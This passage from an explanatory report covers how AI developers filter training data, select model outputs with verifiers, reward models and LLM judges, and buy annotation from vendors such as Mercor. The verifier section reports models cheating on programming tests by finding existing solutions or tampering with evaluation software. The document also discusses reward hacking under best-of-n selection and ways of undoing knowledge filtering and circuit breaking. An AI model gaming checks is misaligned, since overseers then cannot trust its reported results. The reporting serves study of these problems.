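Token filtering and document filtering both brought scores on two medical exams close to chance, though token filtering lowered one of the scores further. Token filtering also slightly reduced biology scores but did not affect other subjects. In a separate comparison of 521-million-parameter models, token filtering removed less biology knowledge than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge.

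In these experiments, even a small increase in random labelling errors made token filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to remove more text, but doing so also made models worse at everything else.

### When related skills remain

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot applied this filtering to a large commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept the model's general coding skills.

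Moonshot measured the result with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the cyber data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Removing the data therefore reduced the improvement over Kimi K3 by only about a sixth, from 57 points to 48.

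To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out where it goes wrong and test ideas over many steps. Ordinary programming tasks train these skills, and a filter for text about hacking leaves those tasks in the data. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text about a subject, which is not always the text that improves a model's ability in that subject.

The case is a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance* because the model was not trained from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3, so cutting cyber material presumably did not affect what K3 had learned in pretraining. Removing that material from pretraining too might have lowered the score further, but K3 solved only a third of the tasks, so most of the new model's skill came from post-training.

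Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solves 85.7% of the tasks. The released Kimi model solves fewer, while the version without the cuts would have solved more.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic and harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. Hacking probably falls in between, since it takes some specialised facts and a lot of general skill.

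### Supplying the missing knowledge

The main objection to filtering is that someone can give the model the information that the filter removed. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and put a passage containing the answer in each prompt. The filtered models performed well with these passages. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself.

The researchers correctly reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model. But a capable model can also explain what it finds and combine it with other information, which a novice may be unable to do.

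Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, did better on this test. Models treated with it struggled to answer even when the passage was in the prompt. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. Using both methods gave the best protection overall, though no model resisted further training on the subject combined with a passage in the prompt.

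Further training alone was less effective at overcoming filtering. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models with post-training safeguards could withstand. That text is still only about 0.06% the size of the original training run in tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They think collecting good material would be harder. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material may be harder to compile.

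Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering when they compared it with RMU, a method that tries to erase a subject after pretraining. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model to match an unfiltered model on medicine, and the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and post-training methods, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. With every method, larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining compute.

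Rathi and Radford also warn that filtering could become less effective in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. They did not see this in their experiments, but their largest model was very small by current standards.

The ability to use supplied text can be an advantage in closed models, because the developer controls access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only. Rathi and Radford suggest further training a separate version of the model on the removed material for such users, which would take far less compute than a new pretraining run.

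## Selecting among a model's own outputs

Models write much of the text used in the later stages of training, and developers filter it as they filter web text. Developers can also ask the model for another answer when one is bad, which they can't do with a web page. In rejection sampling, they have a model produce several outputs for each prompt and train only on those that pass a check or score best.

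### How rejection sampling works

A typical round has six steps:

1. Collect prompts, preferably ones with answers that a program can check.
2. Have a model produce several outputs for each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Check the outputs and discard those that fail.
4. Remove near-identical prompts and outputs.
5. Select by difficulty, so that easy prompts do not crowd out hard ones.
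6. Fine-tune a model on the remaining prompts and outputs.

The developer can then start another round with the improved model.

In 2022, Stanford and Google researchers introduced STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning for each question and is then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Meta used rejection sampling for Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, with a reward model picking the best of several responses. For its R1 model in 2025, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 checked reasoning examples from a version that had already gone through reinforcement learning, then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on them.

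Tencent followed DeepSeek's pattern for a model meant to guide robots. According to *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a version trained with reinforcement learning produced four outputs per question. Tencent kept only outputs that reached the correct answer, and used an LLM judge to reject those with incoherent or repetitive reasoning. It also favoured questions on which the remaining outputs agreed. This left about a million examples. Tencent used them to train an earlier version of the model, because reinforcement learning had made the later version's outputs less varied.

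The outputs can also come from a stronger model. *Marathoner* (2026) used Kimi K3 to attempt 53,000 tasks with three agent programs, which let a model run commands and edit files. The developers kept only the attempts that passed every test and trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. They kept 40,820 attempts, about a quarter of the total if K3 tried each task once with each program.

Reflection used rejection sampling for Beam's SFT data and added a repair step in midtraining. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a model could correct or redo outputs that failed a check, and Reflection dropped those that still failed after a set number of retries. It used many open models to write, solve and check the material so that no single model's tendencies would dominate. Reflection kept a model's answer to a forum question if it was valid but used a different approach from the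 accepted answer.

### Difficulty and duplicates

Rejection sampling favours easy prompts unless developers limit how many correct outputs they keep for each one. If a model attempts each problem eight times, a problem it solves 90% of the time yields about seven correct outputs on average, while one it solves 10% of the time yields fewer than one. The model would then train mostly on problems it can already solve.

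Reflection measured difficulty with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a problem with a 10% success rate has a pass@8 of 57%. For midtraining problems with a computable answer, Reflection chose ones that were hard for the current version of Beam but within its reach, and adjusted the selection as Beam improved.

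A problem that a model never solves may be broken. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, sorted programming tasks by how often a model solved them. Unclear instructions or unsuitable tests were much more common among the tasks it never solved. Reflection also treated low success rates as a reason to check a problem for ambiguity.

Training on several correct outputs for the same prompt may add little over training on one. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with a training set of 17,558 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands, with one solution each. Doubling the set by adding a second solution to each task raised the trained model's benchmark score from 53.2% to 53.9%, while doubling it with new tasks in new environments raised the score to 56.0%. Scores varied by about two to four points between runs, so the smaller gain could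 easily be due to chance.

Reflection looked for duplicates among post-training samples using the same kind of overlap measure as for web pages, but with runs of seven characters. It counted two samples as duplicates at 95% overlap, or at 80% if one came from a benchmark. This method can miss paraphrases and translations, so some repetition and some leaked test questions probably remain.

### Checking with a verifier

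A verifier can check a maths solution by comparing its final answer with a reference answer, and check code by running it against a set of tests. This takes much less compute than asking a large model to judge the output, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the output sounds.

A verifier that checks only the result can pass a response whose reasoning is unsound. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess passes a quarter of the time, and the developer then trains the model on whatever reasoning came before the guess. Tencent intended its judge of reasoning quality to catch such cases.

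Tests for code can reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. The Qwen team found some that required the original programmer's spelling mistakes in the output, so a correct solution would fail, and others that covered behaviour unrelated to the task. In rejection sampling, rejecting a correct solution wastes an attempt, while accepting a wrong one puts an error into the training data.

A model can also pass the tests by cheating. In *The Verification Horizon*, a Qwen model searched for the existing solution in 4.3% of its attempts at programming tasks. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so keeping every attempt that passed would raise their share from 4.3% to 5.2%. Attempts that tampered with the evaluation software passed only 41% of the time, so the same selection would reduce their share.

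The Qwen team responded by removing flawed tasks and monitoring the model's actions during each attempt. Across three versions of a programming benchmark, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. During reinforcement learning, Reflection had an LLM judge examine code that passed its tests, and gave an attempt no credit for correctness if the judge found cheating. Reflection had to keep updating the judge's instructions as Beam found new ways to cheat.

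### The arithmetic of a leaky check

Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are correct, and a check passes 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 200 are correct, and 190 of those pass. Of the 800 wrong outputs, 40 pass. The developer keeps the 230 outputs that pass, and 40 of them (17%) are wrong.

In general, if p is the share of correct outputs, t the share of correct ones that pass and f the share of wrong ones that pass, the share of errors in the selected data is

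(1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With the same check, only 2% of the selected outputs are wrong if the model gets 70% of its answers right, but half are wrong if it gets 5% right. A check that works well on easy problems can therefore fail on hard ones, where a developer most needs new examples.

In the example with 20% correct outputs, adding a second check with the same error rates would cut the share of errors from 17% to about 1% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, since a subtly wrong answer can pass both checks.

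Agreement between outputs is a weak check for a similar reason. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found that on some maths problems the model failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. A developer without a reference answer could mistake that agreement for evidence that the answer was right.

Lee, Rumsey and colleagues (2026), in *FALCON*, measured how much several checks let through. They had a model write questions paired with database queries, and people judged whether each query matched its question. Of 181 pairs, 153 matched and 28 didn't. These are the counts that fit the paper's percentages:

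| Check | Good pairs kept | Bad pairs kept | Bad share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 153 | 28 | 15% |
| Small model trained to spot mismatches | 142 | 8 | 5% |
| LLM judge with a prompt | 146 | 20 | 12% |
| Larger model must reproduce the query | 15 | 2 | 12% |
| Fine-tuned generator must reproduce the query | 6 | 0 | 0% |

The LLM judge let through most of the bad pairs. Requiring a larger model to reproduce the query removed nearly all of them, but also removed so many good pairs that the remaining data was no cleaner than the data the judge kept. The small trained model did best overall. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 28 bad pairs and the cut-offs were chosen to suit each method.

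### Reward models

A program can't check whether a condolence letter is tactful or an explanation is easy to follow. For such requests, developers use a reward model, which learns from comparisons that mostly come from paid annotators. The model reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores:

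P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here σ is the same function that turns a quality classifier's total into a value between 0 and 1. The loss for one comparison is

−ln σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all comparisons.

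The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the loss, so no particular score means that a response is good enough to train on. If every response to a prompt is bad, a developer who keeps the top-scoring response for each prompt will still keep a bad one.

The reward model also learns what annotators preferred, which isn't always what was correct. If they miss an error in a fluent answer and prefer it, the reward model learns to score similar answers highly. How often this happens depends on how reliable the labels are.

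### Taking the best of many

Developers often use a reward model to select the highest-scoring of n outputs, a procedure known as best-of-n sampling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the method works with almost any model and requires no further training of the model that writes the outputs. A developer can show the selected output to a user or save it as training data.

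Keeping only the highest-scoring of n samples changes how likely each output is. If an output scores higher than a fraction u of the model's outputs, selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1), because any of the n samples could be that output and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Since u is at most 1, no output can become more than n times as likely as before.

The usual measure of the overall change is the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs. It comes to

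KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

where the two sides are equal if no outputs tie or repeat. The limit grows slowly, from 0.64 for the best of 4 to 5.91 for the best of 1,000.

Even so, taking the top score from many samples can backfire. The score combines real quality with the reward model's errors, and the highest of many scores is likely to belong to an output that the model overrates. Suppose one output in a thousand is nonsense that the reward model happens to score above everything else:

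| Number of samples | Limit on the KL divergence | Chance that the nonsense wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% |

With 4 samples, the developer would hardly notice the flaw. With 1,000, it would determine most of the selections.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect in an artificial setting. The researchers used one reward model as the "gold standard" in place of human judgement. It labelled comparisons, and they trained other reward models on those labels. They then selected outputs with the trained models and scored the winners with the gold standard. As selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain roughly followed

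gain = d(α − βd), with d = √KL

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the trained reward model, so the peak was predictable. Larger models that wrote the outputs gained less from selection, but their scores peaked at about the same distance.

Researchers have since proved that best-of-n eventually has this problem as n grows, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Training directly on comparisons without a reward model doesn't avoid it either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites experiments in which performance rose and fell in the same way. Combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, according to work discussed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

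Whether choosing from more samples improves accuracy depends a lot on the scorer. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared scorers choosing among 32, 64 and 128 solutions to maths problems. With a reward model called EurusPRM-Stage1, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.0% to 66.3% and then 62.5% as the number of solutions grew. With the paper's own verifier, which can run Python code to check a calculation, accuracy on the harder MATH500 test rose from 73.8% to 76.2% and then 79.0%. Some ordinary reward models also improved with more samples, so running code isn't the only way to avoid a decline.

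Developers who select training data usually take far fewer samples than that. Llama 3's developers typically took between 10 and 30 per prompt. But the effect can build up over several rounds. If a model learned to imitate the best of 4 samples perfectly, the best of 4 from the new model would match the best of 16 from the original. After five rounds of selection, the result would match the best of 1,024. Real training imitates less perfectly, but this buildup is a good reason to collect new comparisons as the model changes, as Reflection did every two weeks.

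### LLM judges

An LLM judge can assess things that tests don't cover, and a developer can give it a rubric to follow. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned web documents into more than a billion questions and answers. A 3.8-billion-parameter judge graded them from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those graded 4 or higher. Models trained on the filtered set did better overall than models trained without the filtering.

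*daVinci-Agency* (2026) used GLM-4.6 to reproduce changes that programmers had made to real software. GLM-4.6 also judged each attempt by comparing it with the original change, under instructions that allowed different code with the same effect. An attempt needed a score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and the model could revise it up to three times using the judge's comments. Because the same model wrote and judged the attempts, it could have missed the kinds of mistake it tends to make, though having the original change for comparison presumably helped.

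Models that judge long programming tasks can fail in more basic ways. The Qwen team used a model to assess whole software projects and found that it often read the code without running it. When it did run tests, it checked individual functions and missed projects that didn't start. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests.

Improving the judge's prompt over four versions raised its accuracy at picking the best attempt from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version with long lists of prohibited commands lowered it to 59.6%, probably because the model couldn't keep track of so many rules.

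A judge that is better at picking the best attempt isn't always much better at filtering out bad ones. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best attempt 70.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%, but the projects they gave at least 8 points averaged 0.615 and 0.611 out of 1, respectively, on the benchmark's own tests. Rejection sampling mainly requires a judge that rejects bad outputs, even if it ranks the good ones in the wrong order.

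Those averages also show how much a judge can miss, since the Qwen team's instructions defined 8 points as a pass. Raising the cut-off to 10 increased Claude's average to 0.721 but cut the number of projects from 139 to 30.

### How much filtering helps

Three papers from 2026 compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered outputs. The number of training examples is in brackets, and the scores in the first row are on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100:

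| Experiment | Before training | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *daVinci-Agency* | 0.405 | 0.205 (1,181) | 0.421 (1,181) |
| Wu and colleagues, easier tasks | 46.2 | 56.0 (35,100) | 56.4 (25,400) |
| Wu and colleagues, harder tasks | 46.2 | 53.2 (7,100) | 55.4 (3,500) |
| *The Verification Horizon*, random sample | 11.41 | 21.61 (9,139) | 23.52 (9,139) |
| *The Verification Horizon*, full set | 11.41 | 24.75 (19,050) | 23.52 (9,139) |

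In the first experiment, the model trained on filtered attempts had twice the average score of the one trained on unfiltered attempts. Most of that difference arose because the unfiltered attempts made the model worse. The filtered attempts improved on the original model by only 0.016. On SWE-bench, which tests fixing real software, the original model scored 0.608 and the one trained on unfiltered attempts scored 0.090.

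That drop is surprisingly large, because GLM-4.6 was training on its own attempts. Training a model on a large, unselected sample of its own outputs should in theory leave it about where it was, since it already produces those outputs at those rates. The unfiltered attempts may have contained worse problems than ordinary mistakes, such as runs that broke off or got stuck. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) gives some support for this. About 35% of its agents' runs were too long for the training limit, and leaving them out worked better than cutting them short, even though it left fewer examples.

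In the other two experiments, a stronger model wrote the outputs, so the student could learn something even from failed attempts. Wu and colleagues' teacher solved 72% of the easier tasks, which involved one collection of files, and 49% of the harder ones, which involved two. Filtering therefore removed about a quarter of the easier data and half of the harder data, so it makes sense that it helped more on the harder tasks. However, the gain there was only 2.2 points, and scores varied by two to three points between runs.

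*The Verification Horizon* shows that the measured benefit of filtering depends on the comparison. Filtered data beat a random sample of the same size by 1.9 points, so the judge was selecting better examples. But the full set, which had twice as many examples, eventually beat the filtered set by 1.2 points. The filtered set reached 23.52 in 426 steps, while the full set had reached only 21.15 after 450 and took 600 to overtake it. The full set's score also varied by several points between checkpoints, so its final lead could be noise.

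A developer with plenty of outputs but limited training compute would probably choose the filtered set, while one who has already generated 19,050 long attempts might prefer to train on all of them. The Qwen team had first used simple rules to remove empty, malformed and timed-out attempts from both sets. If broken runs caused the collapse in *daVinci-Agency*, those rules may have provided much of the benefit before the judge graded anything.

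The criteria for selecting outputs can matter as much as how strictly they are applied. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trained agents to fine-tune other models. The researchers selected example runs by whether the result was good, whether the agent had behaved sensibly, or both. These criteria can disagree, since a run can succeed by luck despite poor methods or fail despite careful ones. Agents trained on runs selected by result alone scored 26.13, compared with 30.66 for behaviour alone and 53.29 for both.

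### Learning from failed attempts

Ordinary rejection sampling discards every failed attempt, which wastes a lot of work on hard tasks. For example, an agent may spend an hour finding the cause of a software bug and then make one mistake in the repair. Reinforcement learning can use such an attempt by making the model less likely to repeat it.

In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) kept failed attempts in the training data and had an LLM judge mark the wrong steps. They left those steps in the model's input but out of the training loss, so that the model could learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. Training only on successful attempts raised the share of software problems the model solved by 2.4 percentage points, while including failed attempts in this way raised it by 3.7 points, to 32.2%.

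Wu and colleagues did something similar with conversations in which a simulated user asks for one change after another. They cut failed rounds from the end of a conversation but kept failures that the agent later repaired. About 70% of the conversations they kept included such a repair.

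## How annotation is contracted out

Developers still need people to compare, grade and write examples. They usually buy this work from data vendors rather than employing annotators themselves. The vendors recruit annotators, assign tasks and check the results. A vendor may subcontract part of the job to other companies, so an annotator can be several contracts away from the developer.

### One project from start to finish

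The developer first specifies what the model should get better at, what each example should contain, how many examples to deliver and by when. The vendor turns this specification into guidelines for annotators and looks for people with the right background, sometimes through a recruiter.

In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Katya (a pseudonym), a content marketer who lost her job to AI, describes her interview with Mercor, a data vendor in San Francisco. A recruiter called Crossing Hurdles had advertised copywriting work on LinkedIn for at least $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor's website, where she had to turn on her camera and talk to an AI interviewer named Melvin. She thought it was a scam and closed the page. A few weeks later, still out of work, she did the interview, and Melvin asked her specific questions about her CV.

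Mercor used AI interviews before it sold any training data. Its three founders started it in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, then switched to supplying professionals to AI developers because so many asked for them. An AI interviewer can screen far more applicants than human recruiters could. Vendors often add a qualification test, in which they compare applicants' work on a few sample tasks with trusted answers.

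Mercor sent Katya an offer some weeks after the interview. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software before joining a Slack channel where several hundred people were already at work. They wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed rubric for judging other answers. Each task took several hours, and the finished work then went to reviewers. On most projects, annotators take tasks from a queue, and reviewers approve, correct or return each one.

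The managers spoke only of "the client", so Katya never learned whose model she was training or what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Mercor then offered her work grading conversations between a chatbot and its users. The onboarding call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract.

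When the vendor delivers a batch, the developer usually inspects a sample and accepts or rejects the batch. The developer can also run an ablation to see whether the data improves a model. Large Chinese developers now run ablations on each vendor's data and permanently drop vendors whose data doesn't help, according to *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the data trade from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

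The same batch of data has helped one developer's model and failed to help another's, since data that fills a gap in one model may repeat what another has already learned. This variation makes it hard for a vendor to prove that its data is good.

### From ratings to whole jobs

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most annotation work needed general skills. Vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of people to write the replies a helpful assistant might give and to rate the model's best answers. Choosing between two answers takes minutes, and many educated people can do it for everyday questions.

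By 2025, developers worried that progress from such ratings would level off. According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because verifiers could check the code. No verifier existed for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers paid professionals to write down what makes one good. Katya's first project was this kind of work.

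The newest tasks are for agents. An annotator, often working with engineers, prepares an environment (a simulated workplace with files and applications), an assignment, and a way to check the result. Mercor bought Deeptune in 2026 for this work. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that Deeptune's staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. Foody had himself invested in Deeptune before Mercor bought it (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

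Mercor tested how much such tasks help by post-training a large open Qwen model on 1,928 of them prepared by specialists. On 480 separate tasks, the share the model solved on its first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That is a large gain from so few examples, but Mercor was testing its own product, and the test tasks may closely resemble the training tasks.

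In China, a record of what a real user did in an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a complex task for around 10,000 yuan, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Ordinary question-and-answer data sells for much less.

### When vendors subcontract

An order that 虎嗅网 describes in its article on the data trade went through four sets of hands. A leading developer in Beijing wanted 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming, and budgeted 5 million yuan, about $740,000. Each company took a share and passed the work on:

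| Payment | Yuan per item | Yuan for the whole order |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to main contractor | 50 | 5 million |
| Main contractor to regional data firms | 30 | 3 million |
| Regional firms to campus agents and group-chat organisers | 12–15 | 1.2–1.5 million |
| Agents to students | 1.5–3 | 150,000–300,000 |

Students at low-ranked colleges did the work and received 3–6% of what the developer paid. At 50 yuan an item, the developer might have expected answers from people with some legal or medical training, but a payment of 1.5 yuan was too low for anyone to spend more than a minute or two on an item.

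Developers usually check only 3–5% of the items in such an order. The subcontractors therefore prepared the first 5% carefully and used scripts to produce the rest. A random sample would have exposed this almost immediately, since about 95% of it would have been scripted items. The trick can work only if the developer checks the items that arrive first, or if the scripted items could pass a quick inspection.

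虎嗅网 took these figures from another outlet and named none of the companies. The figures show how a contracting chain can go wrong, but not how many orders go through similar chains.

### Why developers buy the work

Demand for annotation comes in bursts. Reflection's fortnightly comparisons for Beam, for example, needed 1,000 to 1,500 labels per round, assuming one pair of responses per prompt. If each label took 15 minutes, thirty people could finish in a day or two and would then have no work until the next round. A vendor can move them to another client's project in the meantime. It can also find tax accountants one month and cardiologists the next, much faster than a developer's own recruiters could.

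Industry insiders also gave less flattering reasons for contracting out data work. A data buyer for leading Chinese developers told 虎嗅网 that companies had approved large budgets for chips and data at the start of the year, couldn't get enough chips, and saw little harm in spending the data money. The buyer also said that using vendors put some distance between the developer and data with copyright or privacy problems. Another insider said that staff at many large internet companies are promoted for publishing papers and designing new architectures, so few talented people want to spend their time cleaning data.

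ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used to rely on data from its own apps and on in-house annotation. Over the past year and a half it has switched to buying from outside suppliers on a large scale, according to 虎嗅网's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026). In August 2026, it made AI data and security a top-level department, whose duties include finding suppliers and checking what they deliver.

Contracting out annotation is faster, but it makes it harder for developers to know who did the work. Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher quoted by 虎嗅网, says that a few leading vendors use experts, but that the many small start-ups sell almost entirely model-written data, which a person checks only briefly, if at all. A developer that pays for a lawyer's judgement may therefore receive a model's imitation of it. Handshake AI, a US vendor, employs about 800 experts full-time, which should make it easier to know who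 wrote what.

Developers also lose some control over who knows their methods. Guidelines and grading criteria show the vendor what a developer considers a good answer, and a large order for one kind of task suggests what its model can't yet do. The vendor may be doing similar work for the developer's competitors.

Vendors' own staff change employers too. In September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor, alleging that a Scale employee had stolen documents while Mercor was recruiting that employee. compliancehub.wiki lists the case among Mercor's legal troubles.

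Some vendors also try to create demand. Su describes companies that publish a benchmark that most models fail, then sell training data to developers who want a better score. Low scores help these companies sell data, and some of the benchmarks produce low scores through vague instructions or by marking correct solutions as wrong. Developers should be wary of buying data to fix a weakness that only the seller has measured.

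### The vendors and their clients

The largest vendors are private companies, so the available figures come from press reports and their own statements. They measure different things and come from different dates:

| Vendor | Main business | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Professionals who write, grade and build tasks | Revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Surge AI | Comparisons and expert preferences | Revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024 |
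| Scale AI | Labels, ratings and evaluation | Valued at over $29 billion in 2025 |
| Handshake AI | Expert data through a university network | About 800 full-time experts in 2026 |
| AfterQuery | Training data for newer, more complex tasks | Reported valuation of $3.2 billion in September 2026 |
| UniPat | Evaluation and model-written data in China | Reported valuation of $2.5 billion in September 2026 |

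AfterQuery was valued at only $300 million in April, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*. UniPat was less than a year old when news broke that Alibaba planned to lead an investment in it.

Turing, another US vendor, also started out by matching engineers with employers. Sama and GlobalLogic work more like traditional outsourcing firms, with managed teams for each client. Sama has long employed annotators in East Africa, and GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, has supplied raters to Google.

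In 2025 Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Scale had long served Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, so Meta now owned part of a company that handled its competitors' annotation instructions. This gave those competitors a good reason to send sensitive work elsewhere.

Mercor's annualized revenue had reached $500 million by September 2025, up from $100 million six months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Some of that growth may have come from work that Scale used to do, though developers were also looking for more specialists.

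*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relays details of Mercor's finances that The Information, a US technology publication, found in a company document. Developers of general AI models provided about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection. By June, its revenue was running at $2 billion a year.

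Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so it keeps much less than a software company would. At June's pace, that comes to about $3.7 million a day, roughly in line with The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day.

In November 2026, Foody announced that Mercor had raised $750 million from investors including Nvidia and Salesforce, at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. He also wrote that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid" to train models. But the 30,000 working at any given time are less than 1% of that number, so the network is mainly a pool of candidates. This helps explain how Mercor can staff a project within days and end it just as quickly.

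Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win more clients, including Chinese model developers, according to two people with knowledge of the plan cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The newsletter ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had already sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, according to EconoTimes. ChinaTalk connected nine US vendors, including Surge AI, Turing and AfterQuery, with work for Chinese labs, though the evidence varied by company.

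These sales have become contentious because US export rules restrict chips but vendors can still sell the data. In early December, founders of rivals Scale AI and Micro1 criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese clients. Foody replied that those clients bring in less than 1% of revenue and denied that Mercor helps them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

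The size of this trade is uncertain. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US labelling firms, citing two entrepreneurs who said they got the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. At June's pace, 1% of Mercor's revenue would be $20 million a year, so nearly all of the $500 million would have to go to other vendors. 虎嗅网 estimates China's entire core budget for advanced data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, or at most about $300 million. The two estimates may cover different kinds of data, but the evidence for the higher one is weak.

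### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, hackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free third-party library that connects applications to AI models and has about 97 million downloads a month. A group called TeamPCP had tampered with Trivy, a tool that scans programs for security flaws, and used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's login details. The group then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the site where Python programmers download packages.

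The versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but many systems download updates automatically. The added code searched each machine for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers, who could use them to enter other systems.

On 31 March, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an extortion group that researchers believe was working with TeamPCP, said it had taken about four terabytes from Mercor and put the data up for auction. It listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and around three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents.

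The Next Web presents the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's own finding, but TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), published two days later, reports that Mercor had not confirmed it or the full extent of the breach. The company said only that it had contained the incident and hired outside investigators.

The files may have contained the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, mostly current and former contractors. A leak of recordings or passport scans is worse than a leak of passwords, because people can't replace their face or voice.

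Mercor's clients worried that the stolen files might also describe how they select data, what their labelling guidelines require and how they plan their training. Because several competitors used Mercor, one theft could have exposed the methods of all of them.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated whether the attackers had reached its training data but kept its projects going, and Anthropic made no public comment.

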